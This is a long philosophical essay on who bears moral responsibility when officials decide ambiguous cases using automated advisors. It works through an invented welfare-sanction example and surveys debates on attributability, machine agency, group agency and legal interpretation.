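# Moral accountability for decisions under ambiguity when automated systems act as advisors

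## What does it mean to answer for a decision made on a machine's advice?

Moral accountability for advised decisions is a topic in the philosophy of responsibility that also draws on psychology, military ethics and law. It concerns officials, judges, doctors, commanders and others who must decide cases that their rules leave open, now often with a computer's score or recommendation in front of them. An old view holds that only a human can bear responsibility for such decisions. One version is that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Trystan Goetze's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), traces this version to a 1979 IBM slide. In many workplaces, though, the computer is an automated advisor, a system that gives a person information, a score or a recommendation and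 leaves the final decision to that person.

In an invented case, a benefits officer has the file of a claimant who missed a compulsory interview. The regulations require him to stop her payments for four weeks unless she had "good cause", but don't define the term. The claimant says that her father fell at home that morning, that she stayed with him until a neighbour could take over, and that she rang the office two days later. No guidance covers relatives who need care, and earlier officers decided similar cases both ways. The office's software, which a supplier built from several years of past decisions, recommends a sanction without giving reasons. The officer is free to reject the recommendation, but he accepts it and signs the letter, and the claimant falls behind with her rent.

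Her case is unsettled, meaning that the applicable rules do not determine its outcome because they are vague, conflict with one another or do not cover it. The officer therefore has discretion, the authority to choose among outcomes the rules permit. He could have decided either way without breaking a regulation, so a complaint against him cannot simply be that he misapplied one.

### What "responsible" can mean

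Someone who calls the officer responsible for the sanction could mean several things, two of which philosophers first distinguished in a debate about people with terrible childhoods. According to *Moral Responsibility* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Wolf complained in 1990 that on some theories people are responsible for whatever flows from their own values, however they came by them. She thought this was a superficial kind of responsibility. Gary Watson replied in 1996 that it is not superficial at all, because such conduct reveals a person's "fundamental evaluative orientation". But he agreed that blame requires more. To blame people is to make demands on them and treat them worse when they fail, which raises a question of fairness that does not come up when we only ask whose values an action expressed. A cruel act can fully express a man's own values, and full blame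 can still be unfair to him if a brutal upbringing made him cruel.

A decision has what Watson calls attributability if it expresses the decider's own values. The decider is accountable for it if others may fairly blame or sanction them. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) added answerability, which concerns whether the person can be asked for the reasons behind a decision and can give them. In one of Shoemaker's examples, a mother still cares for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. We can learn a great deal about her from her love, but Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it.

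In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), a reply to Shoemaker, Angela Smith denies that these are separate kinds of responsibility. Shoemaker had contrasted a husband who gives his wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and earns quiet disappointment, with a husband who has affairs, and earns fury. In his view, only the adulterer is accountable. In Smith's version of the flower story, the wife finally loses patience and snaps at her husband. Neither he nor his conduct has changed, so it is hard to see how he has become responsible in a new sense. Smith concludes that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility and that the remaining differences concern how severely to respond.

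This is a good objection to a theory that distinguishes several kinds of responsibility. It is a weaker objection to using those distinctions as questions about the officer, because Smith accepts that a fair response depends on how serious the failure was and on the relationship between the parties. The disagreement over answerability matters more here. In Smith's sense, people are answerable if it makes sense in principle to ask them for a justification, even when they cannot remember their reasons. But the claimant who asks why her father's fall did not count wants someone who can actually tell her. The stricter sense, which requires that ability, is more useful for advised decisions because an officer who relies on a recommendation without reasons may be unable to explain the decision.

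Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or be punished, and it can exist without moral blame. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) retells H. L. A. Hart's story of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. The court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the captain's employer has to pay for the lost lives and property, even though the employer may have done nothing wrong. Similarly, a tribunal could order the benefits department to repay the claimant without finding the officer at fault.

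The everyday word "accountability" covers still more. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, finds that few participants in debates about AI use the word the same way, and distinguishes blame for a wrong from an employee's duty to report to an employer. The two can differ sharply. An officer whose managers inspect his figures every month is accountable to them in the second sense, but the claimant may still get no account from anybody. Lechterman's own example is the World Bank, which, according to one study, answers well to the governments that authorise it but poorly to the people its decisions affect.

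### Whose decision, whose reasons, whose fault

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, distinguishes the questions of whose decision it was, who can justify it and who is to blame if it was wrong. Most of the time, the answer to all three is the same person. But suppose the officer signs without opening the file. The judgement that caring for a father is not good cause came from the software, or from the past decisions behind it, and for Zeiser this makes the sanction less the officer's own. The officer also cannot justify it. The supplier might be able to say which entries in the file affected the recommendation, but that would not explain why those entries should matter. The claimant still has good reason to blame the officer, whose job was to read the file. Zeiser argues more generally that someone who relied on an opaque system may be unable to explain a decision and still deserve blame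 for negligence.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. Suppose the officer reads the file carefully and believes on principle that an emergency excuses a claimant only if there is a record of it. The department has assured him that the software checks ambulance records, and it has found none. But the link to the ambulance service broke months ago, and no one told him. The sanction reflects his own insistence on proof, and he can give his reasons to anyone who asks. Yet blaming him for it seems unfair, because the fault lies with whoever knew about the broken link.

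Senior people are sometimes to blame for a decision because they arranged for their subordinates to be blamed instead. Rubel, Castro and Pham imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject, appoints a committee of people certain to abolish it, and then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. They call this agency laundering, and they object to it mainly because it prevents other people from demanding the real reasons. A benefits department that wanted more sanctions could do something similar by buying software sure to recommend them and praising its neutrality. The officer's signature would then further separate the claimant from the people who chose to impose more sanctions.

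### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls them the control condition, that the person acted freely, and the epistemic condition, that the person was aware of the right things. In its example, John presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.

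The entry lists four things John might have to be aware of before we can blame him: what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and that he could do something else. Philosophers disagree about whether he must be aware of alternatives. Carolina Sartorio argues that people can be blameworthy even if they believe they have no other option, so long as that belief plays no part in their deliberation. The benefits officer knows that he is signing a sanction and that he can refuse, but he may not know that the sanction is unjust, if it is, or that the claimant has no savings to cover the rent.

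Ignorance does not always excuse a mistake. If John threw away the operating booklet unread on his first day at the gym, most philosophers would blame him for his mistake, and an officer who leaves the file unopened is in much the same position. Philosophers disagree about what makes ignorance culpable. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that blame for it must trace back to some earlier act that the person knew was wrong at the time. On that view, an officer who trusted the software because it never occurred to him to check it would not be to blame, and neither would many other people. William FitzPatrick and others ask instead whether we could reasonably have expected the person to avoid the ignorance. The officer is more likely to be blamed under that test, and it seems the better one for someone whose job exists so that a person will look at the file.

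### Three kinds of doubt called ambiguity

The officer might know every fact and still be in doubt because of ambiguity. In decision theory, the study of rational choice, ambiguity refers to odds that nobody can state. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) provides the standard illustration. In the version on EconPort, an economics teaching site, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn and nothing otherwise.

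Many people would rather bet on red than on black. When then offered a choice between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow, many of the same people choose black or yellow, which they know has a 60 in 90 chance of winning. No set of probabilities fits both choices. The chance of red is 1/3, so preferring red to black implies that the chance of black is below 1/3. The second choice adds yellow to both bets, so preferring black or yellow implies that the chance of black is above 1/3. Ellsberg concluded that such people are not acting on probabilities of any kind, although their behaviour is "deliberate and orderly".

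The officer faces ambiguity about odds if he wonders whether a sanction would make this claimant more likely to attend next time and has no comparable records to consult. His main difficulty is ambiguity about a rule, which may be vague, as "good cause" is, or may leave a case out, as the guidance does with relatives who need care. Counting the balls in the urn would end the doubt about black and yellow, but a minute-by-minute record of the father's fall would leave the officer as unsure as before about what "good cause" covers. Ambiguity about values can remain even when the wording is clear. The officer has reason to treat everyone who misses an interview alike and reason to spare a household that did its best, and the regulations don't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

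The discussion below deals mainly with vague or silent rules and conflicting values, and less with unknown odds. A machine's record of success does least to remove doubts of the first two kinds. An attendance forecast proves right or wrong within weeks, but past rulings on "good cause" show only what officers decided, so software that reproduces those rulings perfectly may be repeating the officers' mistakes.

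### Tools that describe, recommend or decide

How much of the officer's judgement a machine takes over depends on its output. A descriptive tool might show him that the claimant attended eleven of her last twelve interviews, or score the chance that she will miss another. COMPAS, a program used in American criminal justice, is descriptive because it scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend but proposes no sentence. A tool that gives advice would recommend that the officer impose the sanction. A tool that decides would stop the payments and send the letter without anyone signing it.

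Some recommendations are predictions of what other people would decide. Zeiser discusses a neural network trained to predict which treatment clinicians would choose for a patient with breast cancer, whose designers suggest that doctors read the predicted probabilities as recommendation scores. The benefits software similarly predicts how earlier officers would have treated a file and presents the result as advice to the current officer. Whether a tool describes, recommends or decides also depends on how it is used. If the officer sanctions everyone whose score exceeds 70, he has turned a description into a recommendation. If he signs every recommendation unread, the software is effectively making the decisions.

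Worries about machines and responsibility began with machines that make decisions themselves. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the usual practice of holding the operator responsible when a machine works as specified and the manufacturer responsible when it is faulty. This practice doesn't work for machines that keep learning while in use. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses a meeting and the firm loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and no operator set it to skip that floor, so nobody had the control that blame requires.

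A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should be responsible, although nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Whether someone should be responsible can be disputed. Matthias also describes a vehicle on Mars, steered from Earth with a long radio delay, that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. In that case, people accept that no one is at fault and share the cost. Anyone who sees the lift case the same way will call the missed meeting bad luck and deny that there is a gap.

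In a footnote about software that detects lung cancer, Matthias dismisses the obvious remedy of having a human expert check the machine's output and take responsibility for it. He argues that the software was meant for places that have no expert, and that if every machine could have one, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". But hospitals, courts and benefits offices now employ experts and run the machines as well, so the officer who signs a sanction has the role that Matthias ruled out. The officer can refuse the advice and, unlike the software, can be asked for his reasons, but he may know too little about the recommendation to justify what he signs. The question is what follows if a machine cannot be responsible and only advises.

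## Can anything but a human be morally responsible?

The view that only humans can bear responsibility for decisions in unsettled cases depends on the claim that machines cannot. In the benefits case, this means the software could not itself be to blame for the sanction. The claim may mean that no machine could ever be morally responsible, that no present machine is, or that we should not treat machines as responsible whatever they turn out to be. Each version needs different support. If responsibility requires feeling, today's machines may not qualify even if later ones do. A society could also have good reasons never to put a machine on trial, even a guilty one. Whether a machine that cannot be responsible must be kept from making decisions is a separate question.

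### Feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, borrows the zombies that philosophers of mind imagine, creatures that are physically identical to us and behave as we do but experience nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity, insult people and apologise to them without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble such creatures in the particular tasks they take over from people, such as choosing job candidates. Her argument runs as follows:

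1. A morally responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value things.
4. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
5. Therefore algorithms cannot be morally responsible.

Most of the dispute is about the link between feeling and valuing. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. When we think of hurting someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch. A robot that carries a stranger's shopping does so only because it was instructed to, since it has no idea what aching arms feel like. Véliz does not require people to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She also points to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse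 and, in her view, cannot appreciate morality.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team that can give a robot any capacity except consciousness and tries to make it a moral agent. The robot would need to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why acts are wrong. Semler argues that it could do all this without feeling anything. It could know that people want to avoid pain, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. Our own moral understanding also goes beyond our experience, because we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer but have no idea what its suffering is like. Semler also describes a zombie that has injured someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers the victim compensation. It is hard to see why not knowing how an injury feels should excuse the zombie.

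Véliz can reply that people who think about octopuses have at least felt some pain themselves. Semler accepts that the examples mostly involve conscious people who lack one particular experience, and that the case for understanding without any consciousness is partly speculative. But Semler also asks how having felt a little pain could reveal what is wrong with very different harms, and I know of no good answer in Véliz's paper. The example of psychopaths doesn't settle the matter either. They may be responsible agents who behave badly, or they may be excused because they govern themselves poorly rather than because they lack feeling.

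Véliz's argument about caring is stronger, since a being could know everything about pain and still be indifferent to it. Semler replies that an agent without consciousness could still desire that others do well, and act on that desire. Whether this is possible depends on what a desire is. Only some theories define desire in terms of feelings, while others identify it with a tendency to act in certain ways.

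Even if Véliz is right about feeling, her argument rules out responsibility only for machines that cannot feel, which in her view includes all present ones. She admits that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, and she allows that machines may one day resemble us so closely that we should be cautious.

### Punishment

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, asks who would answer for a war crime if an autonomous weapon chose the target. After raising doubts about blaming the programmers and the commanding officer, he considers the weapon itself:

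1. We can hold an agent morally responsible only if we could punish it.
2. We can punish an agent only if it can suffer.
3. No machine that we can foresee will be able to suffer.
4. Therefore we cannot hold any foreseeable machine morally responsible.

We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, and this might satisfy a victim's family. Sparrow thinks these acts would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that mattered to us. If we later learned that the robot was innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it and owed it something. Such a machine would be a full moral person, and we would have as much reason to keep it out of battle as we have to keep a human soldier out. Sparrow believes that machines will never reach this point, but he leaves the question open and limits his conclusion to "the foreseeable future". Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous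 Robots*, calls the resulting case against military robots the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

One reply is that punishment belongs to accountability, which is only one sense of responsibility. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some machines can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. They describe a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night. Nobody is watching and turning back would take time, so he drives over the man. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the single goal of maximising profit, does the same thing in the same circumstances. We would call Travis ruthless. Altehenger and her co-authors think we should call Tesber ruthless too, and mean it literally.

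Their defence relies on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory that people are blameworthy if a lack of desire for what is right or good explains their conduct. Arpaly and Schroeder prefer a theory of desire on which wanting something for its own sake means having a learning system that treats it as a reward. Many machines learn this way, so Tesber could want profit. It has no desire to avoid killing, and that lack explains what it did, because its designers could easily have given it this desire and it would then have stopped. A toddler or a dog could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so the theory does not imply that toddlers and dogs are blameworthy too.

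Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that engineers give robots their characters, so a robot resembles a person manipulated into doing wrong. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would still be ruthless if a terrible childhood, or a wicked neuroscientist, had made him so. His history might make it unfair to sanction him, as Watson says of brutal upbringings. The three philosophers' argument doesn't imply that Tesber deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation, so Sparrow could accept all of it. It counts only against the broader claim that no machine could be responsible in any sense. Even then, they acknowledge, a critic may prefer to give up the theory of blame on which the argument relies. I would add that Tesber's indifference to life can be traced directly to whoever made profit its only goal.

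### Moral reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons are objectionable even if they make few mistakes. According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a critical reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, they had two grounds: no code can capture moral reasoning, and the weapons cannot act for the right reasons. Their target was the use of these weapons, but the same considerations yield an argument about responsibility:

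1. A morally responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for moral reasons takes judgement, which no set of rules can capture.
3. Machines can only follow rules.
4. Therefore machines cannot be morally responsible.

Véliz gives an example of how rules go wrong. A programmer who wants a machine not to hurt people might instruct it never to make anyone cry, but then it wouldn't vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but eventually a case will come up that nobody listed. The benefits regulations leave "good cause" undefined for much the same reason.

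Semler answers that this difficulty applies to only one way of programming machines. An artificial agent could weigh considerations as people do instead of consulting a moral rulebook. The benefits software already works without hand-written rules, because it learned from past decisions. But that doesn't give it moral reasons. If earlier officers sanctioned people who missed interviews on Fridays because the officers wanted to go home, the software may have learned to recommend more sanctions on Fridays. It copies patterns in past decisions whether the reasons behind them were good or bad. So the point about rules fails, but the demand that a responsible agent act for the right reasons still stands.

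Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a machine without feelings could in principle meet this demand. They start from John Rawls's view that anyone with two "moral powers" counts as an equal in questions of justice. One power is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in one's own life. Rawls distinguished between acting *from* principles of justice and merely acting in accordance with them, as someone might who complies only when it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think he was worried about reliability. Citizens who act from principle keep to it even when breaking it would benefit them, and a machine could be just as reliable. Researchers could test this by putting the machine in the majority in one simulated vote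 and the minority in another, and checking whether it applied the same principles in both. They could not test people as thoroughly, and we mostly take people's motives on trust.

I doubt that steadiness is enough. One mechanism that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say could make a machine steady is software that monitors its proposed actions and blocks the forbidden ones. But a man whose guard stops him every time he reaches for someone's wallet is not refraining because theft is wrong. They have a better suggestion, which is to look inside a model and find out whether its representation of a principle changes what it does. They say this science is at an early stage. If it succeeds, it could give us evidence about a machine's reasons that we rarely have about a person's, which makes it hard to maintain that no machine could ever act for moral reasons.

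### Resentment and demands

P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), connected responsibility with the feelings we have towards people who treat us well or badly. We resent a man who steps on our hand out of contempt. With a very young child, or someone who is severely deranged, we tend to suspend resentment and think about how to manage or treat them instead. Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) puts the emphasis on demands. To blame people is to address a demand to them, and this makes sense only if they can recognise our authority to make it and hold themselves to it. Applied to machines, the argument is:

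1. We can hold an agent accountable only if it makes sense to address the agent with resentment or demands.
2. This makes sense only if the agent can recognise a demand and take it to heart.
3. Machines cannot do this.
4. Therefore we cannot hold machines accountable.

Whether a machine can be morally responsible depends largely on what it means to take a demand to heart. If it means feeling guilty or hurt, then the argument requires feeling, as Véliz's does, and a machine without feelings does not qualify. Semler concedes that the case for moral agency without consciousness does not refute theories of responsibility centred on emotion, such as Strawson's and Shoemaker's. Taking a demand to heart could instead mean accepting that it is justified and changing one's conduct for that reason. This is closer to Darwall's version, and it may not require feeling.

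Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the best reply to the version without feelings, although they are writing about equal standing in questions of justice and offer no theory of blame. They follow Rawls in thinking that we respect people by being ready to justify our actions to them. An agent can offer such justifications if it has a sense of justice, and it can be owed them if it has its own view of what is worthwhile, because others can then help or hinder what it is trying to do. Neither capacity obviously requires pleasure or pain.

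Suppose the office has put a chatbot in charge of complaints, and the claimant asks it how it could ignore a father lying on the floor. It may well apologise and give sensible reasons. But she wants whoever answers to be bound by the answer next week, when her case comes up again. In a related argument, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that a system which lasts for several minutes might conceivably feel something, but that it is much less clear that it could be a person, because one exercises a sense of justice over a life.

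### Present machines

Philosophers often treat free will as a condition of responsibility, and List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a computer could have it. On his definition, an agent has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, can choose between alternatives, and controls its actions, meaning that its goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. We test whether something meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour describes it as an agent that makes choices. We don't explain an election by listing what happened in each voter's neurons. Similarly, even if a computer's circuits follow fixed steps, the best description of what the whole system does may still refer to options and goals.

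This account of free will is fairly generous, but List still denies free will to thermostats and chess computers, because we can explain them perfectly well without treating them as agents. By that standard, the benefits software probably lacks it too, as does a scoring program like COMPAS. Each takes the entries in a file and returns a result, and describing the calculation seems to explain that result fully. More complex systems could have free will in List's sense, but he would not call them responsible on that basis alone, because he thinks moral responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought. Great apes, for example, plausibly have free will in his sense but largely lack that capacity.

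The automated advisors most likely to pass List's test are large language models, which produce text and increasingly carry out tasks. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no such system is responsible for what it produces:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
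3. Language models have no such thoughts and cannot take their outputs as their own.
4. Therefore language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet compares a model's output to the reading on a thermometer, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text and picks one, often with some randomness. Keshet argues that this is no more a choice than a throw of dice, even when the model writes out steps of reasoning. A model may generate advice to keep promises for one user and a justification for breaking them for another, with no capacity to reconcile the two.

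This argument has weak points. Keshet describes training as learning to predict human-written text, but developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. List would add that a correct description in terms of probabilities does not rule out another in terms of goals. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that leading models already reason about moral cases more consistently than typical people do when someone changes the wording, which weakens the example about promises. These points don't prove that a model's outputs mean anything to the model, but they do show that "it only predicts the next word" is not a sufficient reason to say that they don't.

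The conclusion has better support than this argument alone. Semler thinks a genuine artificial moral agent is still a long way off. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think today's systems have Rawls's two powers, and they expect machines to get them only if developers deliberately design for them. Altehenger and her co-authors say some present or near-future systems can be blameworthy, but only in the attributability sense. So philosophers who disagree about what machines could become can still agree that no present machine is accountable for a decision in the way the benefits officer can be.

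### Companies

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that companies themselves can be responsible, not just as a way of talking about the people in them. They say a well-organised group can have judgements of its own, which we can't simply infer from the judgements of its members.

Suppose that the claimant appeals to a panel of three. The panel may uphold the sanction only if she could have told the office that morning and caring for a relative is not good cause. The members think as follows:

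| Member | She could have told the office that morning | Caring for a relative is not good cause | Uphold the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each ground and then draws the conclusion, it upholds the sanction, although two of its three members oppose it. If it votes only on the outcome, it rejects the sanction, although a majority accepts each ground for upholding it. A panel that has to give consistent reasons must sometimes reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Brown and Clark can each truthfully say they opposed the sanction, yet the panel imposed it and can state its reasons.

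List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge its options on the evidence, and controls which option it carries out. Some companies seem to meet these conditions. Economists routinely explain what firms do by treating them as agents that choose between options in pursuit of profit. Kendy Hess, whom List quotes, goes further, saying that companies act freely and are morally responsible for what they do.

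An individualist will say that only the three panel members are to blame, because of how they voted. The table shows that a panel's judgement can differ from that of most of its members, but we need more argument to show that the panel itself deserves blame. Still, many people blame companies and not just their current managers, for example when a firm conceals a danger for decades while its staff come and go. If they are right, moral responsibility doesn't require being human.

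Companies also raise a problem for some of the arguments about machines. A company feels nothing beyond what its members feel, and it cannot suffer when a court fines it. Anyone who thinks it can be responsible in its own right must either drop feeling and suffering as conditions or say that the members supply them. Semler notes that defenders of a consciousness requirement can say the members supply it, because companies contain conscious people. The benefits software has no members. Companies are therefore a good counterexample to the claim that only individual humans can be responsible, but not to the weaker claim that nothing can be responsible unless it includes humans. Defenders of the weaker claim must explain what the humans contribute. For Véliz and Sparrow, that would be a capacity to feel or suffer, which other beings could share. The law treats companies as persons, but that doesn't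 settle whether they are morally responsible, since lawmakers can grant that status for convenience.

### Treating machines as responsible

Véliz also has a practical argument that does not depend on her views about feeling. If we blame algorithms, she says, the people who designed, bought and were supposed to check them will escape blame and have less reason to be careful next time. She thinks punishing a robot would be "mere staging" and would gain us nothing, because it would neither help us understand the robot nor make anyone more accountable. This supports the claim that we should not treat machines as responsible, which could be correct even if some machine really were responsible.

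In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that blaming machines can do much of what blaming people does, and that this gives us some reason to extend the practice to machines, though other considerations could outweigh it. Their later paper with Schulte explains that blame can protest against what happened, show which values we hold and start a conversation about them, all without anger. That conversation may be with other people rather than the machine. For example, a claimant who tells a newspaper that the software is heartless might start a public argument about how the office treats carers, even though the software will not learn from it.

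She could start the same argument by calling the department heartless, and the department can change its policy. This seems to me a serious weakness in the case for blaming the software, at least while the software is an advisor that people chose and could replace. People can blame both, and Altehenger and her co-authors still want strong incentives for safety and compensation for victims. But a department that bought software to avoid blame would be glad if its customers blamed the software. Experiments can test whether blaming a machine reduces the blame people receive.

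Véliz also says that humans are responsible for the tools they create and manage, but this does not follow from the fact that the tools are not responsible. As she points out herself, hurricanes cause terrible harm without any agent, and people built Matthias's lift without being to blame for what it did. Showing that the software is not to blame for the sanction therefore does not show that the officer, the supplier or the department is.

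## How do people decide when the rules do not settle a case?

Whether the benefits officer deserves blame for the sanction depends partly on how he should have applied the words "good cause". Legal philosophers have long argued about such cases, usually with a judge as the decision-maker. They disagree about whether there is a correct answer that an official can miss, or only better and worse choices. More recently, psychologists and lawyers have run experiments on what people actually do, and some of the results count against the view that judges mainly apply the law.

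### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases around it. An official can apply the rule in the core without asking whether it is a good one, but must use discretion in the penumbra, where the rule does not settle the case.

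Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that better drafting cannot remove the penumbra of unclear cases, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but until a child arrives with an electric toy car, they have not considered how much quiet they would give up for the child's pleasure. Similarly, a claimant who missed her interview because she was unconscious in hospital clearly had good cause, and one who preferred to stay in bed clearly did not, but the woman whose father fell is somewhere in between.

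Lon Fuller replied that even the easy cases depend on a rule's purpose. If some local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park, the truck would be a vehicle, but the ban on vehicles does not seem aimed at memorials. Fuller's other example is a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man nods off upright while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. The rule seems to be aimed at the second man, even though only the first is sleeping.

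A defender of Hart can say that the truck does break the rule and that the park should make an exception for it. The advantage is that people who disagree about a rule's purpose can still know what it forbids. Purposes can also be as unclear as words, so an officer who looks to the purpose of the regulations may be unsure what it is. If the department holds interviews to help people find work, it gains little by punishing a woman who rang to explain herself. If it holds them to make attendance a habit, every accepted excuse weakens the habit a little.

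Ronald Dworkin argued that the law still determines an answer when the rules do not. One of his main examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The will was valid and the statute made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance because nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin thought principles like this are part of the law even if no legislature has enacted them. In his view, the right decision in a hard case follows from the interpretation that fits past law well enough and shows it in its best moral light. Only an imaginary judge with unlimited time and learning, whom he called Hercules, could work this out in full.

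This dispute affects what the claimant can complain about. Hart and Dworkin could agree that the benefits rules alone do not determine her case. On Hart's view, she can say that the officer chose badly, but not that he withheld money the law already entitled her to. On Dworkin's view, she may have been entitled to it all along. Critics of Dworkin point out that competent lawyers who know all the facts still disagree about hard cases. He answered, correctly, that people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. But if nobody can demonstrate the right answer, it is hard to blame an officer just for missing it. A reviewer can more easily check whether the officer considered the things that mattered.

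Aristotle described a different remedy, equity, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws are general, but on some subjects no general statement is correct in every case. When a law produces a bad result in an unusual case, the person deciding should correct the law by asking what the lawmaker would have said if present. Aristotle compared equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone. Equity goes further than Hart's discretion, because it allows an official to depart from words that clearly apply. The "good cause" exception looks like equity written into the regulations, because it leaves officers to work out when a four-week sanction would be too harsh.

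### Officials with too many files

Hercules has unlimited time, but the officer may have forty files to get through by evening. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argues that officials in his position, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, make policy as well as carry it out, because a government's policy towards its citizens is in practice the sum of what these officials do. They cope with the pressure by inventing routines. For example, the officer might start accepting only excuses supported by a hospital letter. No regulation requires a letter, but his routine makes it a rule for the claimants whose files he handles, and he would reject the excuse of a daughter who has no letter because she looked after her father at home.

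*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) uses Lipsky's idea to study an American child-welfare agency. It divides discretion into professional expertise, value judgements and mental shortcuts. Caseworkers have to weigh the competing wishes of different clients, and their own moral beliefs affect how they do it. But an organisation's culture can lead staff to make quite different decisions from those their personal values would produce. Two officers with the same convictions may therefore treat the same claimant differently if they work in different offices.

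### The letter of a rule and its purpose

Hart and Fuller both relied on readers reacting to examples as they did. In 2020 Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida published four experiments that tested those reactions. In the first, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one ran around barking, so that customers would not have to put up with such nuisances. Of these volunteers, 97% said that another unruly dog would break the rule, and 7% said so of a goldfish. They split almost evenly on a guide dog, with 48% saying that it broke the rule.

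The second experiment used four rules to test cases in which a rule's text and purpose conflict. In one story, John bans shoes from his flat to keep it clean. A guest who tries on brand-new shoes there breaks the text of the rule without dirtying the floor, while a guest who comes in barefoot after walking in mud obeys the text but defeats the purpose. Both text and purpose affected the 200 participants' judgments, but text had the larger effect. Across the four rules, participants had a 62% chance of seeing a violation in cases like the new shoes and a 22% chance in cases like the muddy feet.

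Those rules had clear wording, but the third experiment used 24 borderline cases, which makes it closer to the officer's problem. In one, a law forbids drivers to send text messages, and a driver, Felipe, dictates a message to his phone and crashes. One group judged whether people like Felipe had broken the rule, another whether they had done what its words described, and a third whether they were morally to blame. Across the cases, judgements that someone had broken the rule correlated about as strongly with judgements of blame (0.61) as with judgements about the wording (0.55).

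The change might have come from the unclear wording or from the way the researchers asked, since each person now answered only one question. In a fourth experiment, with 364 people, the researchers went back to clear wording and varied the questions. When they did not ask about blame, participants gave cases like the new shoes and cases like the muddy feet almost the same score for rule-breaking, 3.46 and 3.54 out of 7. When the researchers also asked about blame, the scores were 4.58 and 3.45. This is probably because people who can express blame separately take the question about the rule to be about its words. So the preference for text in the second experiment came partly from the questionnaire. A benefits form with separate boxes for the claimant's conduct and her fault might have a similar effect on officers.

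The participants were volunteers from social media who read short stories with nothing at stake. The stories also stated the purpose of each rule, so participants did not face the officer's uncertainty about why the department holds interviews.

### Judges with the same file

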